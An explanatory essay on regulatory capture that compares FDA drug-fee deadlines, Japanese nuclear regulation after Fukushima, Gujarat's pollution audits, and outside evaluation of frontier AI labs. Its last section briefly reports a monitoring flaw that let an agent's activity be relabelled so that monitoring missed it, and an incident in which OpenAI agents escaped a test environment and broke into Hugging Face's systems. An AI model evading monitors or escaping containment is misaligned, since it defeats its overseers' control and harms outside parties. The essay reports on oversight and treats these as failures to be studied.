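The peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it. Drugs with a six-month deadline showed the same bunching. The FDA was about eight times as likely to approve one in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth.

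In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers, Zucker and Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA's hurried decisions were worse than its others. Of the drugs it approved close to a deadline, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the drugs it approved at other times.

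The FDA found mistakes in the data, and its economist Clark Nardinelli wrote to the journal. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the agency's own records were also missing many. He published his data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News reported that, after the corrections, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

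The corrected result still looks bad for the deadlines, but it depends on few drugs. The percentages imply about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of those 13 turned out to be errors, the rate in the first group would fall to 9 per cent, so a dispute over a handful of warning labels matters a good deal.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each one treated, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, and the number of drugs the company had already gotten approved. Carpenter and colleagues found that the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, though this figure is probably less reliable because withdrawals are rare. The researchers suspect that the problem arises at the end of a review, when the FDA should be settling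 how the label will describe the risks to doctors.

Nardinelli and two colleagues, Schick and Lanthier, challenged this study too in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the study ignored obvious alternative explanations and that its data contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing factors, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA's economists have an interest in defending its decisions, but they also know its records better than outsiders do.

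Drugs that are difficult to review might explain part of the link. If a drug's trial results are ambiguous, reviewers may need every day they have, and the drug may also be more likely to hurt people later. In that case, haste would not have caused its safety problems. However, some difficult drugs also miss the deadline, and the comparison group, which includes them, had fewer problems.

Both studies compare drugs within the fee system, so neither shows that American drugs became more dangerous after 1992. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could still do more good than harm, because patients also suffer while waiting for useful drugs.

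### The money or the deadline?

Drug regulators also hurry when no money is at stake. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea surged in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays, although the regulators had no formal quota to meet. December accounted for 18.64 per cent of approvals, compared with about 8 per cent if they had been spread evenly over the year. The drugs approved in these surges later had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths.

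This evidence supports Carpenter's claim that hurried approvals are less safe, since it comes from different researchers and mostly different countries. But it weakens the case against the fees. If officials rush to finish reviews before Christmas, they might also rush to meet a ten-month target even if Congress had set it without charging companies fees.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn drew a similar distinction. Psychiatric Times reported their argument that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently, and more safely, by relying more on staff and less on deadlines. Companies might be less willing to support this, because they pay their fees in return for the deadlines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes predictable, timely review as the law's central promise.

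### How Congress used the 2007 renewal

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Each renewal gives the industry a chance to ask for better terms. It also gives legislators a bill that almost everyone wants to pass, so they can attach other measures to it or attach it to a larger bill. In 2002, Congress passed the renewal as part of a law on bioterrorism, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008).

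In 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Before the 2007 renewal, the case had exposed a weakness in the FDA's powers. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, but once a drug was on sale, the agency had little power to make the company study its risks further or strengthen the label's warning, and mostly had to negotiate.

Congress used the 2007 renewal to give the FDA the power to order a company to carry out safety studies after approval and to change a drug's label. For a drug with serious risks, the agency can also require a safety programme, which may include enrolling every patient in a central registry.

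Congress thus tightened the rules for an industry that was paying for about half of the FDA's drug reviews. The industry's money may have mattered less because Congress, rather than the FDA, made the decision. Companies also needed the bill because without it, the fees would have lapsed, leaving the FDA with fewer reviewers and slowing approvals. They therefore had good reason to accept safety provisions they might have fought in a separate bill.

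The Vioxx withdrawal, three years before the renewal, would have put pressure on Congress even without the expiry date. The expiry date may therefore be a better explanation of when Congress acted than of why. But the new powers were still in use in January 2026, when the FDA discussed them with patient groups and other outsiders. If economic dependence determined the outcome, one would expect those powers to have faded once public attention moved on.

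The same law kept the review deadlines, so Congress added controls after approval but didn't change the pressure before it. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published their study about six months later, and the next renewal was not due until 2012. Congress could have changed the law sooner, but a fixed schedule makes it easy to put off acting on new evidence until the next renewal. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in March and April 2008, without waiting for Congress.

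An expiry date can also help people who want weaker rules. House Republicans tried to use the expiry of the EPA's fees in 2026 to loosen the chemicals law. Drug companies have less room to use this tactic, because a failed renewal of the drug fees would delay their own products.

### The renewal due in 2027

The current drug fees expire on 30 September 2027. The FDA negotiates the next set of promises with the industry, publishes a draft for comment and sends it to Congress, which can change it (Holland & Knight, *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*, 2026). The law also requires the agency to consult patients, consumer groups, doctors and scientists (FDA, 2025).

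Companies get far more of the agency's time than these other groups. FDA's record of the talks, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 meetings with the industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with everyone else up to 9 January. Many of the 57 dealt with technical matters such as factory inspections, and patient groups may not have wanted to attend a dozen sessions on finance. Still, the companies were negotiating, while the other groups were only giving their views.

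The industry's negotiators come from two trade associations, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) and PhRMA, and from individual companies. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that employees of Amgen, Eli Lilly and Bayer attended a steering committee meeting in March. In April the agency gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement. The groups raised concerns about public health and transparency, and asked for independent researchers to have access to data, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting. A month later, the agency told patient and consumer groups that the negotiations had closed.

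The agenda for the 16 September public meeting listed FDA officials and industry negotiators together as presenters of the proposals (FDA, *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, 2026). BIO (2026), which calls itself "a lead industry negotiator", supports the agreement.

The published terms are fairly modest, although a process this close to the industry could easily produce a captured rule. An outside assessor would study how the FDA handles first reviews of applications and communicates with companies. The agency would prioritize questions about the design of a drug's most important trials. It could also extend a deadline once when an inspection finds problems at a factory, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The extension would slightly reduce the pressure to rush a decision. Companies also have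 a reason to accept it, because the alternative may be a refusal and a new round of review.

The FDA has proposed fee incentives for companies that run clinical trials in the United States, which would make the fees a tool of industrial policy as well as a source of income. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (November 2025) reported that the Trump administration had apparently set aside its long-standing unease about user fees, and predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use the bill as a bargaining chip.

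The FDA has until 15 January 2027 to send its recommendations to Congress, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The new Congress that convenes that month is not bound by the deal and can add safety measures, as Congress did in 2007.

### Companies that cannot take their fees elsewhere

A drug company that dislikes an FDA decision cannot take its application and fee to another American regulator. Congress sets the amount the agency may raise, and companies must pay their share to sell drugs in the country. The FDA can therefore reject a drug from one of its largest payers without risking its budget. An auditor has less protection because the company it audits can replace it.

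The FDA's economic dependence therefore differs from that of the agency in the earlier example, which set its rule too low because strictness was expensive. The FDA could lose a lot of fee revenue by being slow but loses little by being strict, although the two are connected because careful reviews take longer. Even so, there is much better evidence that the FDA hurries some decisions than that it approves drugs to please the companies that pay it.

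The industry as a whole has more influence than any single company, because the FDA needs an agreement that Congress will pass. According to FDA minutes of the finance talks, the two sides discussed lowering the limit on the agency's reserve of fee money from 14 weeks of spending to 12 by 2030, and the industry had expected the reduction to start a year sooner. A smaller reserve would leave the agency more exposed if a later renewal lapsed. The law offers some protection, since the fees must add to the money Congress provides, not replace it.

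The strongest argument for the fees is that they paid for experts at the FDA, which made it less dependent on drug companies for information, though more dependent on them for money. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Some of that growth may have come before the fees began in 1992 or been funded by taxpayers. But an agency with a large scientific staff can question a company's account of its own trials. The FAA, by contrast, had 24 engineers to oversee Boeing and left most of the judgement to Boeing's employees.

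The fees also help pay for Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records for signs that a drug already on sale is harming people. Sentinel gives the FDA evidence that does not come from the manufacturer, but the agency has to discuss the system's funding with the companies whose drugs are being monitored. FDA records show that Sentinel came up in four meetings with the industry in November and December 2025. On 10 December, the industry made a counterproposal to the agency's plans for post-approval safety, and by 7 January the two sides were discussing draft wording. Patient and consumer groups had their own session on Sentinel two days later.

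## Nuclear power in Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's government relied on its nuclear power companies for electricity and regional income, and its regulator relied on them to explain how their reactors worked. Drug regulators at least use companies' fees to employ scientists who can question the companies' claims.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the defences of Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The flood cut power to the systems that cooled the fuel, and three reactors melted down. Both TEPCO and the regulator had known for about five years that a flood could do this.

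### A regulator inside the energy ministry

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Japan has almost no oil or gas of its own. Before the accident, its 54 reactors supplied around 30 per cent of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). A NISA official who ordered a long shutdown would therefore have created a problem for her own minister.

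Towns near the plants depended on them too. Under laws passed in 1974, the government paid grants to places that accepted power stations. The towns also taxed the plants, but this income shrank as a plant aged and lost value. A town that had built its budget around one reactor therefore had a reason to ask for another.

NISA's officials typically changed posts every few years, as Japanese civil servants do, so few knew reactors as well as the companies' engineers did. Some senior METI officials took jobs with power companies when they retired. In January 2011 a former head of the ministry's energy agency became an adviser to TEPCO, and he resigned a few weeks after the accident.

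### Fifteen years of scandals

Scandals led to several reforms before 2011, but all of them left the regulator under METI. In 1995 the operator of Monju, an experimental reactor, hid video footage of a coolant leak. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura mixed uranium in buckets and set off a nuclear chain reaction, which killed two of them. The government created NISA in 2001 as part of a general reorganisation of the ministries. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reviewed NISA's work and wrote safety guidelines, but it had a small staff and could not give orders to the companies.

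NISA's first large test had begun in 2000, when an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the government that TEPCO had hidden cracks. The investigation took two years, and officials passed the engineer's name to TEPCO. When the falsified records became public in 2002, TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by the following spring the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

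The reform that followed was partly good. The old rules in effect required an ageing reactor to stay as good as new, which gave companies a reason to hide harmless cracks. The new rules let a reactor run with a small crack if engineers could show it was safe. The government also set up a body of technical experts to support NISA. But these changes were about the honesty of inspections and had little to do with what a reactor should be able to withstand. In 2007 the companies admitted that they had falsified many more records. The operator of the Shika plant, for example, had concealed a chain reaction since 1999.

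In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued its first thorough revision of the seismic guidelines since 1981, covering both earthquakes and tsunamis. The law gave NISA no clear power to apply new standards to reactors already licensed, so it asked the companies to check their own plants. TEPCO postponed its planned completion of the work at Fukushima Daiichi to 2016.

### What the regulator knew about tsunamis

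Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) to find out why nobody had acted. It was the first inquiry of its kind in 66 years of post-war government, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of four investigations of the accident. Its ten members and their staff heard almost 1,200 people and could ask the Diet to use its legal powers to obtain documents.

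In its July 2012 report, NAIIC concluded that since 2006 both NISA and TEPCO had understood that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave no specific instructions. At the three reactors that melted down, TEPCO had carried out none of the reinforcement the new seismic guidelines called for, and NISA had tacitly accepted the delay.

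NAIIC also found that the industry had influenced an earlier rule. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. NISA handed over the evidence only after NAIIC used its legal powers. The episode supports NAIIC's charge of regulatory capture.

TEPCO had two reasons to resist new rules. The rules could interrupt operations, and they could help residents suing to close a plant, because a stricter standard would suggest that the old one had been too weak. Officials had a similar problem because they had told the public for decades that the reactors were safe, and each new requirement would cast doubt on those assurances. The earlier assurances made the rules harder to correct, a form of path dependence that can persist without equipment or training to sustain it.

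The government's own inquiry gives the best defence of NISA and TEPCO in *V. Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, which describes a real disagreement among seismologists. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. Many experts thought that earthquakes repeated past patterns, and hardly anyone expected one as large as the 2011 earthquake. A government council on disaster planning, which did not regulate power companies, left tsunami earthquakes out of its plans for the Fukushima coast.

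The disagreement also made the danger look smaller in calculations. Using a method that gave weight to both theories, TEPCO estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed to withstand, and decided that the risk was not high. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a great tsunami at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another thinks it impossible. Giving the groups equal weight produces an estimate of 1 in 2,000, so the company can treat the experts' disagreement as a lower risk.

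In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the 2002 warning to Fukushima Daiichi and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres, at a site where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question further and did not give NISA its 2008 estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The scientific doubt was a fair reason to hesitate over an expensive sea wall, but a much poorer one for leaving emergency generators and switchboards in basements that any flood on the site would fill. Watertight doors and a spare power supply on higher ground would have cost far less, and TEPCO could have installed them without waiting for the seismologists to agree. NAIIC also thought that emergency measures the United States adopted after the September 2001 attacks might have prevented the accident. NISA knew of these measures but did not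 pass them on to TEPCO.

### Was Japanese culture to blame?

In his introduction to the English edition of the report, NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster more broadly to Japanese habits of obedience, group loyalty and reluctance to question authority.

Critics found this cultural explanation too general. According to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, extracted in University of Chicago's *Featured Topics / 特集*, Japan has traditionally attributed its successes and failures to the same cultural traits. Traits used to explain both do little to explain why a safety rule failed. The same page includes an extract from CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, arguing that governments and the nuclear industry collude throughout the world. Japanese culture also can't explain why FAA managers overruled their own experts on the 737 MAX's rudder cable.

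The report's other findings are more useful because a legislature can act on them. It can move a regulator out of a ministry or give it power over old reactors, but it can't make people less obedient by passing a law. Still, Kurokawa's commission made a practical point when it warned that renaming the institutions and replacing the people in them would not be enough.

### The new regulator

The Diet replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened in September 2012. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with the Diet's approval. The agency is attached to the environment ministry, but no minister can overrule the commissioners on safety.

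NRA staff who join from a ministry that promotes nuclear power cannot return to it, so they have less reason to please their former employer. The law allowed exceptions for the first five years. Most of the NRA's first employees had worked for NISA, because few other people in Japan knew how to regulate a reactor. The NRA absorbed NISA's technical support body in 2014 and now has about 1,100 employees.

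The most important change was that new standards applied to old reactors. Every existing reactor had to meet the standards that took effect in July 2013 before it could restart. If the NRA tightens a standard later, it can require operating reactors to comply as well.

This requirement gave the companies a reason to satisfy the NRA quickly, because after 2013 a reactor stayed shut until its owner had done so. Under NISA, a reactor had kept running while its owner put off the seismic checks, much as American chemicals stayed on sale while the EPA gathered evidence against them.

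### Restarts and refusals

World Nuclear News reports that 15 reactors had restarted by September 2026. The NRA has formally refused one, but refusals understate how strict the standards are. *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 24 of 57 commercial reactors were being decommissioned in January 2026. Some of these were wrecked in 2011 or had already closed by then, but owners gave up others because the upgrades would have cost too much.

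The NRA has also been willing to stop reactors it had approved. Its standards require each plant to have backup control centres in case of a terrorist attack. In 2015 it gave the companies more time to build them, but in 2019 it refused a further extension. The following year both reactors at the Sendai plant shut down because their centres were late. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after serious security failures, and it kept the ban for more than two and a half years.

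The reactor the NRA refused was Tsuruga 2. The 2013 standards forbid important buildings above an active fault, and expert panels concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that one lay under the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024). The owner disagreed and applied to restart anyway. The NRA suspended its examination for a time because it doubted the company's geological data, as the industry association JAIF records, and issued its final refusal in November 2024.

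The eleven-year delay in acting on the panel's finding was long, but it put nobody at risk because the reactor was shut throughout. The case is also a weak test of economic dependence, because Japan had managed without Tsuruga 2 since 2011 and refusing to let it restart took no electricity from anyone.

### The law on operating life

The Diet's 2012 reform limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In May 2023, after the war in Ukraine had raised fuel prices, the Diet loosened this limit. The maximum is still 60 years, but a company can now exclude time that a reactor spent shut for reasons such as safety reviews and court orders from the count. A reactor that started in 1985 and spent 12 qualifying years shut could run until 2057 instead of 2045.

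The same law moved the decision on extensions to METI, the ministry from which the Diet had separated the regulator 11 years earlier. The NRA still does the technical checks. A reactor needs NRA approval to run past 30 years, and again at least every ten years after that.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. Radiation makes a reactor's steel vessel brittle, but this hardly happens while the reactor is switched off. Regular inspections may also be a better guide to a reactor's condition than its age. But cables and concrete deteriorate whether or not a reactor is running, and designs become outdated.

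The NRA's commissioners normally agree, but they approved their part of the plan by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change was not based on any new scientific finding and did nothing to improve safety. NRA officials had also discussed the change privately with METI officials before the commissioners took it up. The rule against NRA staff returning to METI had not prevented officials from the two bodies from working out a policy together.

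### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA still gets much of its information from the companies it regulates. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake, and Chubu shut the plant's reactors at the government's request after Fukushima. To restart two of them, Chubu had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might face.

Chubu told the NRA that it had run 20 simulations under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. But its employees had first chosen the result they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). For example, if honest simulations gave strengths between 80 and 120, with an average of about 100, an employee who preferred 90 could submit that result with 19 others that averaged 90. Each simulation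 would be genuine, and a reviewer who checked all 20 would find nothing wrong.

Outside lawyers hired by the company found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The manipulation had begun by about 2012, and managers dismissed employees' warnings in 2019 and 2021.

The NRA did not notice, and in September 2023 it broadly approved the figure for the strongest shaking, more than nine years after Chubu's first application, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told the newspaper that such data needs highly specialised expertise, and that weak checks inside the company may have let misconduct grow. The experts at Tsuruga could examine the rock, whereas the evidence at Hamaoka was in simulations that Chubu had left out. The NRA could have made the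 trick much harder by choosing the 20 sets of conditions itself.

A whistleblower eventually told the NRA, which opened an investigation in February 2025. Chubu admitted the fabrication that December. The admission took ten months, compared with two years in the TEPCO case. The NRA halted the review in January 2026. In July the NRA revealed that Chubu had tried to hide evidence from the investigation, according to *La carte et la situation des centrales nucléaires japonaises en 2026*, a survey of Japan's reactors on Nippon.com. Chubu withdrew its applications in September, and its president and chairman resigned.

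Hamaoka is therefore strong evidence that the regulator still depended on utilities for information after the reform. The public was safer than in 2011 mainly because the reactors had to stay shut during the review, whether or not the NRA could detect the fraud.

### What the disaster made possible

Executives had lost their jobs over the earlier scandals, but the government still needed most of the reactors. When TEPCO closed its 17 reactors in 2003, officials worried about summer blackouts in Tokyo and pressed for restarts. After Fukushima, nuclear generation stopped within 14 months. Imported fuel was expensive, but Japan had shown that it could keep its electricity supply running without nuclear power. So a threat to close reactors lost much of its force just as the Diet was writing the new law.

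Party politics also helped. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had built Japan's nuclear industry, was in opposition in 2011. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the party feared that the government's inquiry would blame past LDP governments, so it pushed for a separate one under the Diet. That inquiry uncovered the most damaging evidence about the regulators during the LDP's years in power. The 737 MAX crashes likewise forced changes that years of audits had not, but Congress left the FAA in place, while the Diet replaced Japan's nuclear regulator.

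The government's interest in nuclear power has since returned. In February 2025 it dropped its long-standing aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and promised to use existing plants as fully as it could, partly because it expects data centres for generative AI to need more electricity. In July 2026 it announced plans to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident, but in November it delayed restarting a second one there because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

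The standards for old reactors have so far survived this change of policy, although the limit on operating life has been weakened. METI also still helps discipline the companies. On 6 November 2026 it ordered Chubu to improve its operations, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. Chubu submitted its plan 20 days later to the industry minister, whose ministry is also responsible for getting more reactors running.

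## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

Chubu Electric chose which simulations Japan's nuclear regulator saw. In many industries, companies also choose who checks them. They hire private auditors to inspect their accounts, kitchens or chimney emissions, and can hire different ones the next year if they dislike the results. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

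### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, because government inspections were not working. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to do the audit, which required the firm to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board.

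Under the rules, the board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Officials, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

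The researchers and the board tested a different system at 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the rest they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
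- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 50 per cent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were over the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, while the engineers' readings showed no such cluster. This ruled out a form of regulatory capture that the auditors' readings alone might have suggested, in which the board set a limit that plants could just meet.

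Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 of every 100 readings under the old rules and about 5 under the new ones. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the difference did not come from using better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extreme readings account for part of this, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or power supply as a penalty. If the board had never punished anyone, honest audits would probably have done little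 to reduce pollution.

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could have kept the extra money and taken a bribe as well. Even with checks, lenient auditors would still have won more business if plants had kept choosing their auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which is some separate evidence that the payments had an effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

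The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so they did not test whether plants would have paid into it or how hard plants would have fought a law requiring them to pay.

In Gujarat, auditors needed the plants' money, so the board lacked reliable information about pollution. Officials knew the system was bad but didn't know which plants were cheating, and they gave the audits only a cursory review. The industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't acting on them, but the court refused.

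### Who lets the evaluators in

AI companies have similar control over the people who evaluate their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts, rarely made public, that let a developer influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Some evaluators charge the developer a fee, and those funded elsewhere still need its invitation. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and set very short deadlines, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

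METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. In August 2026 it reported raising $71 million from donors in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give it access to their models and the credits it needs to run tests.

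Losing access is worse for an evaluator than losing a fee. If an evaluator with ten equal clients angers one and loses its fee, its income falls by a tenth, and a donor might make up the difference. But only the company can supply a model it hasn't released. The evaluator can test the public version later, but that is too late to warn people before the release. Its donations may shrink too, since donors presumably give partly because it can test models that others can't.

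A company can also reduce access without ending it. It might allow three days of testing instead of three weeks, or withhold some records, and outsiders might never find out. Donations can therefore remove an evaluator's need for a developer's money, but the evaluator still relies on the developer for information.

Evaluators do have some bargaining power, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas plants in Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to choose from. A developer that dropped a respected evaluator would struggle to find another whose approval meant as much.

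Even an evaluator that nobody could pressure would have to take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current assessments of AI companies at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible. Contributors to the paper include staff of three evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and access if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

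### Desks and badges

One way to reduce this reliance on trust is to let evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses for its own work. METR found that changing a single software setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring missed it. Someone sending questions to the model from outside the company could not have found this flaw.

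The second attempt followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI extended their visit from two days to six so they could fill gaps in their evidence. But they could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could remove almost anything from their report that was not already public.

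In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered much better terms in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Evaluators such as METR would get desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge, and the White House's voluntary accord later that month encouraged companies to use outside auditors.

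Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. But the law requires banks to accept supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement at any time, though breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing.

The right to remove sensitive information could also prove broad. On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was developing AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions but that "we redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up, and he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His reasons may well be good, but outsiders can't judge them without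 seeing the redacted material. The project began before Amodei's offer, so it does not show how the new terms will work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators say whether any redaction affects their conclusions, which would at least tell readers when to be careful.

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to talk to them. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, October 2026), a repost of a CNBC report, covered OpenAI's dismissal of three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If he is right, an evaluator with a desk at OpenAI may learn less than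 the pledge suggests.

### Is METR independent?

David Sacks has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the New York Post, gives a longer version of the case. METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's. Several people at METR have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. El Destape adds that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

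METR's refusal to take the companies' money doesn't answer the critics' charge of cultural capture. The critics may be right that METR and the companies share assumptions, but people with the same background can still disagree, and The Blaze does not identify any finding that METR softened.

METR's November report doesn't settle the matter. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for a company that was preparing to sell shares and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, so an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic might have left it out. But Anthropic itself warns that AI is speeding up, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A better test would be a case where the evidence suggested that a danger both organisations had warned about was smaller than they thought.

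Charnock and colleagues say that excluding everyone with past ties to AI companies would leave too few qualified evaluators. They suggest that evaluators disclose their connections, rotate between assessments, and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. Rotation may not achieve much by itself. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, but false reports continued because the plant chose the next auditor. Rotation also might not correct shared assumptions if each new evaluator came from the same circle. Adding a second evaluator from a different background would be a more direct remedy, because people who distrusted METR could see whether the two agreed.

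### Private auditors or a central regulator

Sacks also opposes a public alternative, a national body that would test and approve models before release. In August 2026 he said such a body would cause long delays and become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

Supporters of private governance share his worry about a central regulator. If one agency approves every model, companies only need to influence that agency. A government could instead license several independent verification organisations, private expert bodies that check whether AI systems meet set standards. If one became too close to the industry, the government could withdraw its licence and the others would continue. California created an official designation for such bodies in September 2026 but did not require AI companies to use them.

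But companies can capture private auditors too, as they did in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms competed for business. Plants didn't need to influence the board because they could find an auditor that would pass them. Competition between auditors makes audits worse when the customer is a polluting plant that wants a pass.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that the same could happen to verification organisations if they get used to working on the developers' terms. Developers are also helping to build the market for evaluations. Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

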